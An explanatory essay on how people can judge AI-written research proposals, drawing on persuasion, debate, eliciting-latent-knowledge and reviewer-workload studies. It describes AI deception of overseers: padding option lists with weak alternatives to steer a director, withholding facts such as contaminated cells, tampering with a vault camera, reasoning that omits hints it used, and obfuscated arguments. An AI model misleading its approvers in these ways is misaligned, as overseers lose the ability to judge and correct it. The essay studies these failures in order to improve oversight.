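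A small choice can matter even more when some proposals are more dangerous than others. Refusing one experiment that would make a virus more transmissible conveys at most one bit of information, but it could matter more than every other decision the laboratory makes that year. Counting bits still helps show where to look. A director who wants to know why she never sees a certain kind of drug should study the first cut, because the thirty candidates left after it won't show her the reason.

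### Can an AI talk an approver round?

So far the AI has only chosen what to offer, but it could also argue for its proposals. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who tried to change their mind, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

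This study compared AI models with expert human persuaders, and the audience were not experts. Elite competitive debaters, some of them world champions, moved people 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and professional canvassers moved them 6.9 points. The AI models moved them about 13.9 points in the first two experiments. Debaters who then practised against the AI reached 9.7 points, which was not a reliable improvement. In the fourth experiment, people could give away part of a £1 bonus, and the AI raised over three times as much extra money for charity as the canvassers did.

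The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People were also bad at noticing errors. How strongly they suspected the other party of making things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false.

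These results are worrying for an approver who reads long, detailed proposals, but she knows her subject, whereas the people in the study were online volunteers discussing public policy. The closest evidence on expertise is that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Knowledge helped only slightly, but even the more knowledgeable volunteers were not specialists. A haematologist should catch a false claim about a leukaemia drug more often than a member of the public catches one about taxation.

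The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect fell to nearly nothing. This is reassuring about lasting beliefs, but an approver usually signs soon after reading. A pause before signing might help, though the researchers took no measurements between the day of the conversation and five months later.

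There is much less evidence about scientific proposals. In the study by Si and colleagues, reviewers preferred the AI's ideas before anyone carried them out but not afterwards, and Wen and colleagues found that impressive mathematics misled experts. Both results suggest that a proposal's presentation can sway specialists, but neither study varied the presentation while keeping the idea the same. A direct test would have reviewers score the same ideas in a plain version and in a version that an AI had written to win approval. It would cost little because nobody would need to carry out the ideas.

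### Ordinary bias and aims of its own

Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that an AI with misaligned objectives could persuade the people whose job is to audit it. Their own AI persuaded people because the researchers told it to. Many of the effects in this section don't require even an instruction to persuade. A model that has learned to write long, confident text will produce proposals dense with claims whether or not anything depends on the reviewer's approval.

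| Effect on the approver | Does it need a proposer with aims? | How she could look for it |
|---|---|---|
| The list is narrow | No, habits from the training data are enough | Ask people or a different system for ideas and see how many are new |
| Polish raises the scores | No | Have someone put every proposal into the same short, plain format |
| She approves because she knows too little to object | No | Study a few proposals in depth and see how often she changes her mind |
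| The proposal is only just better than refusing | Yes, if it happens regularly | Change the fallback and see whether the proposals change |
| Weak alternatives surround a favourite | Yes, if it happens regularly | Add candidates from outside the list |
| Facts that count against a proposal are missing | Not necessarily, since the AI may have overlooked them | Compare the proposal with its sources |

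The aims may belong to the company, as with the firm that earned more from larger programmes. Training can produce the same behaviour without anyone intending it. If developers rewarded an AI for the total budget of the proposals that directors approved, it would learn to ask for about as much as the directors would accept.

An AI that deliberately pads a list with bad options can steer a good judge more easily than a poor one. Suppose it wants the director to pick one particular drug of average quality, and fills the other 29 places with drugs two standard deviations worse. If her r for ordinary drugs is 0.3, the favourite will reach her top five about 36% of the time, compared with 17% if all thirty were equally good. If her r is 0.6, it will do so about 69% of the time, because she more reliably notices that the alternatives are bad. Polish, by contrast, is most effective on a judge who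 can't see the underlying quality.

Romer and Rosenthal proposed a test of their model that could be adapted to AI. Oregon law set each school district's fallback budget at its 1916 spending plus 6% a year. If school boards were exploiting their power over the agenda, districts with a low fallback should spend more than otherwise similar ones. A laboratory could run a similar test on an AI by telling it in some cases that refusal would leave a good programme running, and in others that it would leave nothing. An AI that is bargaining should offer the director worse proposals when she has more to lose by refusing, while one that is merely biased should make much the same proposals either way. The director would have to rate the proposals without knowing which cases they came from, and a capable AI might recognise the test.

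## Can AI help people judge proposals they could not judge alone?

Paul Christiano has described a dilemma for anyone who approves the work of a very capable AI. In his example, the AI recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can either approve the design and see whether it works, which means simply trusting the AI, or refuse whatever they don't understand and permanently give up a large part of what the AI could do for them.

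The director of our leukaemia laboratory faces milder forms of this dilemma. With a judgement accuracy of about 0.25, she can tell good proposals from bad ones to some extent, but she misses most of what separates them. Another AI might explain the proposals to her, attack them or check them. This help is worth having only if it makes her more accurate, because if it only makes her more confident, she will approve more proposals without judging them any better.

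### What the proposal leaves out

Christiano gave the name *informed oversight* to the problem of rating an agent that knows more about its own action than the overseer does. In the original example, the overseer wants an AI to produce original art but can't tell from the finished work whether the AI plagiarised it. Similarly, an AI may have read that a line of leukaemia cells is contaminated and still propose using those cells without mentioning the contamination.

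A page on the LessWrong forum, *informed oversight*, treats the problem formally. Agent A produces an output y with a true value U(y), and overseer B gives it a score B(y). Ideally,

B(y) = E[U(y) | everything A knows]

where E is an expected value, so that her score is the best estimate anyone could make with A's information. One attempted solution is to let B see A's thoughts as well as its output, but then B has to understand something about how A thinks.

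People can read the reasoning that many language models now write before they answer, but it can leave out things that influenced the answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints about the answers into test questions and looked at cases where a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in about 39%.

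Developers could also reward the agent with the overseer's rating plus a bonus for an informative explanation. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that this goes wrong when a good explanation would lower the rating. Suppose the director would give the proposal 0.9 if she didn't know about the contamination and 0.2 if she did, and the largest possible bonus is 0.5. The agent earns 0.9 by leaving the contamination out and at most 0.7 by explaining it.

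*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a sharper version of the problem, in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. One sequence swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera, and its predicted video looks perfect. The AI must in some sense have information about the tampering, because otherwise it couldn't have predicted the video. The problem is to get that information out of it.

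The obvious method is to add a *reporter*, a part of the model that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. Developers would train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer and hope that it also answers truthfully in harder ones. But two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what a person watching the video would believe. The two agree whenever people can see the truth, but when the diamond is a convincing fake, the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it copies those mistakes.

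An assistant like this would answer the director's questions about the cell line with the same conclusions she would have drawn from reading the proposal herself, so she would become more confident without learning anything new.

Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, announced their work in *ARC's first technical report*, which describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. Extra cameras might help, but the researchers didn't want to depend on them, since a powerful AI would then search for plans that fool every camera.

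The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* includes a proposal for telling the two reporters apart. It compares a world where the diamond is safe with one where a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera. The video is the same in both, so the human simulator gives the same answers. Developers could therefore reward reporters whose answers differ. This would rule out the simplest human simulator, but a reporter might also earn the reward by varying its answers for some irrelevant reason.

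### Criticism from another AI

A critic doesn't need the proposer to be honest. It could search the literature, find the report of contamination and show it to the director, who would then only have to recognise the flaw.

The clearest evidence that AI can help reviewers comes from computer code, where it is possible to check whether a reported bug is real. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes a model that OpenAI trained to criticise code. The model caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also reported some bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who used the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and raised fewer false alarms, so its help made them more accurate.

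In research, the evidence is mostly about the quality of reviews. The machine-learning conference ICLR ran a randomised experiment in 2025 in which an AI commented on reviewers' drafts, for example when a criticism was too vague. About 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews, and researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised ones more informative. The experiment couldn't show whether reviewers became better at picking good papers, because nobody knew which papers deserved to be accepted.

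The AI reviewer in the study by Kirgis and colleagues raised many of the objections that human experts later made, so AI critics can find real problems in research. False alarms are a bigger worry for research proposals than for code. A programmer can run the program to see whether a bug is real, but if a critic invents a plausible objection to an experiment, the director may cancel the experiment and never learn that the objection was wrong.

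### Two AIs arguing

Letting the proposer reply is one way to correct a mistaken critic. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AIs should argue opposite sides of a question while a person judges. Suppose the case for an experiment rests on ten claims, each of which rests on ten more, and so on for four levels. That makes 10,000 lines of argument, far too many to read. In a debate, the opponent attacks the line it thinks weakest, and the judge follows only the four steps in that line. If a capable opponent can't refute that line, it probably couldn't have refuted any of the others.

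Christiano's main doubt is whether debate favours true answers or only answers that are easy to defend. He imagines a clever person who knows no calculus judging a dispute between two quantum physicists. He can see how such judging might work but finds the prospect intimidating.

Two recent studies tested debate on people with mistaken beliefs. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds while the judge asked questions. In others, a single copy argued for one answer, equally likely to be right or wrong. This second arrangement, called *consultancy*, resembles the usual position of an approver, who hears only from the proposer.

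*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with 507 people. The questions were about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of at most 100 words each. About half the judges began with a false general belief about their topic.

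| Subject and type of help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, only 49.3% of judges who began with the right answer kept it after a single adviser argued against it. Advisers also raised the confidence of judges they failed to correct. Judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after gained about twice as much confidence from a single adviser as from a debate.

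Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score to measure how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy. The score is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the truth, so lower is better, and always answering "50%" would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser, so those with one adviser would have scored better by answering "50%" every time. Debate made judges both more accurate and better calibrated.

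The judges' starting accuracy of 63.2% corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.26 with the truth, almost the same as the figure we assume for an expert judging research proposals. After a debate, the correlation was 0.41. If debate helped our director as much, her expected gain from picking five of thirty proposals would rise from about 0.36 to 0.59 standard deviations of quality. This is probably too optimistic, because the COVID-19 claims had settled answers and the debaters could cite sources for them.

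Some of the improvement in the 2026 study may not be due to debate. The debate group began at 41.3%, below chance, and a group that starts unusually low tends to score higher when tested again. The 57.6% it reached, with fewer than 100 judges, is only modest evidence that it did better than chance. The evidence is stronger when those judges are combined with others who read a debate before discussing it in a group, since 61.3% of the combined judgments were right. Judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. A vote weighted by confidence was right 65.3% of the time. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy.

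Debate had less consistent effects when weaker AI models were the judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though chance could explain the drop. In the earlier study, AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, more often than the people themselves.

The usefulness of debate for research depends on what the debaters know. Carro and colleagues cite work by Elasky and colleagues (2026) finding that debate helps only when the debaters can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can. The debaters may well know better than the director whether a cell line is contaminated. But when the question is whether an untried drug will work in patients, they may be guessing too, and the director will learn mainly which guess is easier to defend.

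### Checking a proposal piece by piece

Christiano also hoped to split the work of judging among a team of AI assistants. To help the director judge how good an experiment is, her assistants would answer smaller questions, such as whether the cited papers exist, whether the dose is safe and whether the sample is large enough.

In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained a model to help people repair complicated programs by dividing them into pieces that each do a simpler job. With this help, non-experts solved a third more problems and matched experts who worked without it.

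The parts of a scientific report that are easy to check tend not to be the parts that matter most to an approver. Kosmos's developers, who published the system in 2025, had scientists check individual statements from its reports. About 85% of the statements about data analysis were accurate, as were 82% of those about the literature, but only 58% of those that combined the two into an interpretation. A director who saw that the citations and calculations were correct might reasonably but wrongly trust the conclusion too.

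Long arguments are also hard to check. If an argument has twenty steps and a checker judges each one correctly 95% of the time, the chance of judging all twenty correctly is only 36%. An AI that wanted to mislead could use an *obfuscated argument*, a long chain with an error that even a capable opponent can't locate, though the opponent can fairly object that the conclusion looks wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate in 2025 meant to deal with this, but the work is theoretical.

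### A forecast from a separate model

The director could skip the argument and ask a second AI how likely the experiment is to succeed. AI forecasters can beat experts in narrow tests, as did the trained model that picked the better of two machine-learning methods. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo and colleagues (2024) showed people and models two versions of a study's abstract, one with the result altered. The models picked the real one about 81% of the time and neuroscientists about 63%. But scientists write the background of a real abstract already knowing the result, so the text may contain clues to it that a proposal can't.

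Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues tested whether people forecast better with help from an AI assistant. They gave 991 people questions about future events and let some of them consult an assistant. Those people were about a quarter more accurate than a control group, even when the researchers had told the assistant to be overconfident. This suggests that part of the benefit came from having to think the question through. These were general forecasting questions, so we don't know how much scientists would gain.

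A forecaster could still withhold information. Scientist AI is meant to reduce this risk. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, imagines it sorting statements into true, false and unknown. He argues that, with enough data and computing, the worst such a system could do is answer "unknown" when it has the information to answer "true" or "false", so its confident answers would be reliable. To learn about an uncertain event, such as whether an experiment will cause harm, a person would ask whether the probability lies between, say, 0.9 and 0.95, because the answer is either true or false.

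Bengio accepts that this doesn't fully solve the problem of latent knowledge, but thinks it is enough for safety because people can refuse any action the system isn't confident about. That works well for a dangerous experiment. It would help less with the accelerator, where refusing whatever the system isn't confident about brings back the original dilemma. He also can't completely rule out that the system's words will come to mean something different from what people mean by them.

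### When the checker shares the proposer's blind spots

All of these methods are weaker if the checker makes the same mistakes as the proposer. If two checkers each miss 20% of flaws and their misses are unrelated, 4% of flaws will get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, about 14% will. Adding more checkers doesn't solve this, because if one flaw in ten is invisible to every model trained on the published literature, a hundred such models will still miss it.

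In the extreme case, a model checks its own work. According to Ding and colleagues, the developers of ChemCrow, an AI system that uses chemistry tools, found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated itself.

Checking a proposal with another company's model helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they were from different companies. If that continues, better models will make fewer mistakes but be worse at catching each other's.

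Variety among AI judges still helps somewhat. The 2026 debate study used panels of seven AI judges, some of them told to hold false beliefs. After discussion, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels built from several models and personas. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, it fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. In panels of copies, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. Going from three judges to seven made no reliable difference.

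Our director should therefore value a checker that draws on different evidence more than one that is merely clever. An AI that has read the same papers as the proposer will probably share its belief in a famous result that never replicated, unlike a technician who has tried and failed to repeat that result in the laboratory.

### Testing instead of judging

When an idea is easy to test, nobody needs to judge the argument for it. A pilot experiment doesn't have to be very reliable to predict an idea's quality better than an expert can. Suppose the director runs a small pilot of all thirty proposals, and the results have a correlation of 0.5 with the proposals' true quality. Picking the five with the best results gives an expected gain of about 0.73 standard deviations, twice what she gets from her own judgement. Combining the pilot results with her judgement raises the gain only to about 0.78,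 assuming her errors are unrelated to the pilot's.

Pilots can mislead, though. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested dropped promising hypotheses after weak tests on small or synthetic datasets. If an AI designs the pilot for its own proposal, it may also choose a test that the proposal is likely to pass.

In mathematics, a program called a proof assistant can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. The person approving the proof doesn't need to follow it, no matter who wrote it. She still has to check that the formal statement means what she thinks it means, and decide whether the theorem was worth proving. For the accelerator's physics argument, a program could check the mathematics but not the assumptions about how the magnets behave.

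Benchmarks do something similar for computing. Ding and colleagues describe systems such as FunSearch, which made advances in mathematics by having a language model write programs and an automatic evaluator score them. But a score is reliable only if the measurement behind it is. Ding and colleagues also mention A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that reported making dozens of new materials. Other scientists later questioned whether it had identified them correctly. People also can't always rerun the tests. Of the 24 research systems in the survey, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run.

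Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, described in August 2026, show how much easier it is to judge ideas that can be scored with little effort. (Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend.) When the target is a measurable failure, researchers can test an idea and see how much the failure shrinks, so it hardly matters whether the idea sounded promising. People still have to judge whether an improvement on the measure would hold up outside the test.

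Many research agendas have no such score. Suppose an AI proposes a programme to find out why leukaemia returns after remission, with the first useful results from patients expected in eight years. The director can count papers or test drugs on cells in the meantime, but a programme could do well on both and never help a patient. If she approved such programmes one after another, she would see the results of only three in a thirty-year career, which is too few to learn much about her own judgement.

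### Is judging research easier than doing it?

All of this help assumes a person can judge work she couldn't have produced. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, argued in a 2022 essay that evaluating is generally easier than generating. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and customers can judge a smartphone they couldn't build. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike extends the claim to academic research, including alignment research. He admits that peer review is noisy, but points out that reviewing a paper takes a few hours, while writing one takes hundreds or more.

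John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, disputes the general claim that checking an answer is easier than producing one. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), he suggests that people get this intuition from problems such as guessing a password, where checking is easy by definition. His counterexample is a program that eventually stops running. Such a program is easy to write, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

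Wentworth has also argued from a shopping example. A portable air conditioner with a single hose blows air out of the room, which draws warm air in from elsewhere, but buyers feel the cold air at the front and give it good ratings. Christiano disputed how much worse this makes the machines. The example still fits research well, since a reviewer also sees what a proposal's writer chose to emphasize.

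The programming example rules out a general law but doesn't settle what is true of research. "Easier" can also mean either faster or more reliable. Judging a proposal certainly takes less time than carrying it out, as Leike's comparison of hours shows, but the judgment isn't necessarily reliable. In the study by Si and colleagues, the scores that reviewers gave ideas before they were carried out were mostly only weakly related to the scores afterwards. Leike's claim holds up best for recognising a flaw that someone else has found, so critics look like the most promising kind of help.

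In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how hard it is to judge. Research that aims to improve a number is the easiest, because anyone can see whether the number went up. Empirical science is harder to judge, but experiments give regular feedback. Conceptual research, such as an argument about how a future AI would behave, is the hardest because it has neither experiments nor formal proofs to settle disputes. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about automating empirical research safely, and suggests using it to help people judge conceptual research better. For example, researchers could run many experiments on which kinds of AI help make reviewers more accurate.

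That order makes sense, but the methods would have to keep working on questions where nobody can check the answer. Carlsmith also distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. By judging the process, people could trust the accelerator design because the same AI's designs for smaller machines had all worked. But people would have been able to check those smaller designs, and as with the reporter that watched the vault, a perfect record on easy cases doesn't show how the AI will behave on the hard one.

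## How can approval work when proposals outnumber reviewers?

A critic, a debate or a pilot experiment may make approvers more accurate, but each takes up some of their time. AI systems now produce work much faster than people can read it, so approvers may run out of time before they reach the limits of their judgement.

### How fast the work arrives

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Earlier that year, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had presented ten results. Those ten were a selection of work on long-standing problems, so the two numbers aren't quite comparable. If refereeing a manuscript takes a week, one mathematician would need nearly fourteen years to referee all 722. Many come with proofs that a program can check, but someone still has to decide which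 manuscripts are worth building on.

The best records of reviewers' workload come from software, where every change is logged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reads before accepting. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many as in early 2025, and it labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. There were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice the load.

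The reviewers coped by reading less. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that people commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, but the share approved without comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and handled the extra load by approving twice as many without comment as before.

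He and colleagues did not find a drop in quality. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the earlier reviewing had added little, or the AI reviewers caught problems that people no longer looked for. These measures are coarse, though, and would miss a security hole that nobody has found yet.

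Open-source projects show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that in AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by more than half between early 2024 and mid-2026. By the end of that period, people reviewed fewer than 30% of the changes from accounts that submitted hundreds a quarter. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which many AI-written pull requests received no review, and the people who did respond were often steering the agent instead of judging its code.

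Some developers expect people to stop looking at individual pieces of work. Bodkin and colleagues quote Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, describing a stage at which hundreds or thousands of agents run and a person will "steer by intent and monitor by exception". He said Anthropic was one step short of that stage.

### A week of proposals

Suppose the AI in our leukaemia laboratory writes 200 proposals a week, and the director and two colleagues can each spare ten hours to review them. That gives them nine minutes per proposal. The researchers in the study by Wen and colleagues had about as long for each pair of methods, and did no better than chance. If the three approvers instead took ninety minutes over each proposal, long enough to open the main sources, they would review 20 and leave 180 unread.

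Whether approvers should skim every proposal or read a few carefully depends on their goal. If the laboratory can run only ten experiments a week, they need to find good ones, and skimming may be the right choice. Skimming 200 proposals and picking the best ten gives an expected gain of 2.04 × r standard deviations of quality, where r is the correlation between the approvers' ratings and true quality. Reading a random 20 carefully, with an r of 0.25, and picking the best ten gives a gain of only 0.19. Skimming is therefore better as long as its r stays above 0.09, so careful reading is better only if skimming reduces the approvers' accuracy by more than three-fifths.

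If most proposals are small computations that could all go ahead, the reviewer's job is to stop the bad ones. Skimming then looks much worse, because the reviewer has to notice one wrong detail in a proposal that otherwise reads well.

### What people do when requests keep coming

Coding agents provide unusually good evidence on how people handle many approval requests, because they often ask permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about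 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six that the classifier let through, so adding their refusals would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%, a gain of about half a percentage point.

Anthropic published the study to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with the classifier, so it had some interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. That may explain why they caught so few dangerous commands, but it doesn't explain why they caught fewer as the session went on, since the stakes were the same throughout.

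People review some requests more carefully than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Plans come up less often than commands, and users can usually tell whether a plan is what they wanted. This is encouraging for research proposals, which are more like plans than commands, although many of those rejections may be requests for a small change. A director who received 200 plans a week might also start to review them with as little care as commands.

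Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic explains that experienced users watch for trouble instead of approving each step.

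That is probably part of the explanation. But when Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for interruptions, 32% were to correct the agent or supply missing technical context, and 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, so some interruptions come from impatience. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, so the rise in trust may partly reflect who stayed. And watching an agent works only if problems show up while it is running, which is less likely for an experiment on the wrong protein than for a program that crashes.

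Expertise only partly protects reviewers against automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Bodkin and colleagues cite a more hopeful 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

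### Where to spend too few hours

The director has four obvious rules to choose from. The table compares them, assuming that four of the week's 200 proposals have a serious flaw, such as a contaminated cell line, and that a ninety-minute reading catches one 60% of the time. For a nine-minute reading, the table uses the 14% catch rate that Anthropic measured for dangerous commands. Applying that rate to research is a guess.

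| Rule | How the 30 hours go | Flawed proposals caught, out of 4 | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 9 minutes on each of 200 | 0.5 | Attention |
| Review by stakes | 90 minutes on each of the 20 that matter most | 1.8, if the 20 include three of the four | Whatever the sorting misplaces |
| Approve standing criteria | Writing and revising rules that software applies | Those that the rules anticipate | Judgement of unusual cases |
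| Audit a random sample | 90 minutes on each of 20 drawn by lot | 0.2 | The power to stop the other 180 |

Reviewing every proposal preserves the formal claim that a person approved each one, but it also trains reviewers to click "yes" because nearly everything they see is fine.

Reviewing only the proposals with the highest stakes can work even if the sorting is imprecise. If reviewers read 20 of 200 proposals, they catch more flawed ones than they would by reviewing everything, as long as those 20 include more than about 23% of the flawed proposals. A random 20 would include 10%. But stakes are hard to judge in advance. A cheap experiment can redirect a laboratory for years, and if 150 of the 180 unread proposals concern the same protein, together they determine what the laboratory works on, even though none of them seemed important.

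People don't automatically pay more attention to harder work. On Anthropic's public interface for developers, people had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, a group that included finding unknown security holes. Agents can help by stopping to ask for clarification, which Claude Code does more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps only when the agent recognises that it is unsure.

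Under standing criteria, the director approves a rule once instead of reviewing each proposal. For example, she might allow any test of an already licensed drug on established cell lines if it costs less than $2,000. She then has time to think the rule through properly, and the number of proposals no longer matters. But a proposal can meet every condition and still be pointless, and if developers train the AI on what passes, it will learn to propose many experiments priced just under the limit.

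People who are tired of reviewing also write rules that are too broad. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule that let some commands run without asking. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs that can run almost anything. These users had approved standing criteria that excluded very little. Paper Pilot is stricter because its written conditions can only block work, and a scientist must still approve the work at each gate.

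An audit of a random sample stops very little directly. Its value lies in measuring how often things go wrong. If a fraction f of proposals would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding one, and if only 5% would fail, it takes 90. In our laboratory, 2% of proposals have a flaw and an audit catches 60% of those, so each audit has a 1.2% chance of finding one. The director would need about 190 audits, which would take nearly ten weeks, for a 90% chance of finding a flawed proposal. By then about 1,900 proposals would have gone through, roughly 38 of them flawed.

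She would do better to combine the rules. Standing criteria could cover cheap, reversible work, and most of the thirty hours could go to proposals that are costly or use up something irreplaceable. The remaining few hours would go to a random sample of all 200, including those the criteria had rejected, because otherwise nobody would learn that a rule was wrong. She could also limit the AI to its best 20 proposals a week, which would leave time to read them, but the AI would then choose which 180 she never saw.

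### A named person with reasons

These rules determine which proposals a person reads. Heidari and Mohseni are more concerned with who is accountable for the choice. They derive a two-part test from the view that one indispensable aim of science is for people, collectively, to understand the world in service of human ends. First, scientists may delegate a task to AI only if their community can still understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and keeps the skills to do so. Second, accountable people must judge which questions matter and what findings mean. Heidari and Mohseni assume that AI is better than people at the core tasks of science, so that improvements in AI won't make their argument obsolete.

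Under this test, a named researcher must be accountable for each research question a team pursues, endorse it for reasons she can state, and have real authority to reject what an AI proposes. AI may generate the candidate questions, but people set the standards for judging them. When people override the AI, they do so openly so that others can dispute the decision. Funders and the communities that the research affects set the priorities, and researchers choose questions within them.

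Heidari and Mohseni rely on accountability because colleagues can check whether a person can defend a hypothesis without the AI's help, but nobody can observe whether she really chose it when the AI had ranked it first. For example, Heidari discloses in their paper that she took the wording of the two-part test from Claude's suggestions, with minor changes. By the paper's standard the test is still hers, because she endorsed it, could have refused it and can be questioned about it.

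One person can answer for a handful of proposals. With 200 a week, each of the three approvers would have to answer for about 67, and their named approvals would soon mean little more than the silent approvals at He and colleagues' company. Heidari and Mohseni would let people delegate many routine choices, as long as they keep control of the standards and the authority to reject. In practice, that roughly means standing criteria for ordinary proposals and a named approver for important ones, though someone still has to decide which proposals are important.

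Heidari and Mohseni also distinguish *verified* findings, which scientists have checked by accepted methods, from *understood* ones, which members of the community can also explain and contest. They argue that a paper should say when it relies on a finding nobody understands, and that scientists should first try to understand the findings that would do serious harm if wrong or that many others depend on. They approve of releasing results openly with machine-checkable proofs, but disapprove of releasing them faster than a community can examine them. OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts seems to have done both.

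### Would a perfect AI make the choice for us?

Heidari and Mohseni consider the objection that an AI that understood human values perfectly could pick the research questions itself. They point out that most people affected by research have little say in it now, and they would welcome AI that gathers the public's preferences and proposes agendas. But they deny that values are fixed facts for an AI to discover. Following the philosopher Philip Kitcher, they hold that people settle which questions are significant by deliberating together, so even an AI that picked the right question would have bypassed the deliberation that makes it right. This is why they make the comparison with an election. They add that human decisions provide a check that doesn't depend on the system being checked.

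The reply is convincing when people can understand the options. For example, a charity may have to decide whether to fund research on leukaemia in children or in the elderly. Parents, patients and doctors can argue about that without knowing any biochemistry, and it is important that they do.

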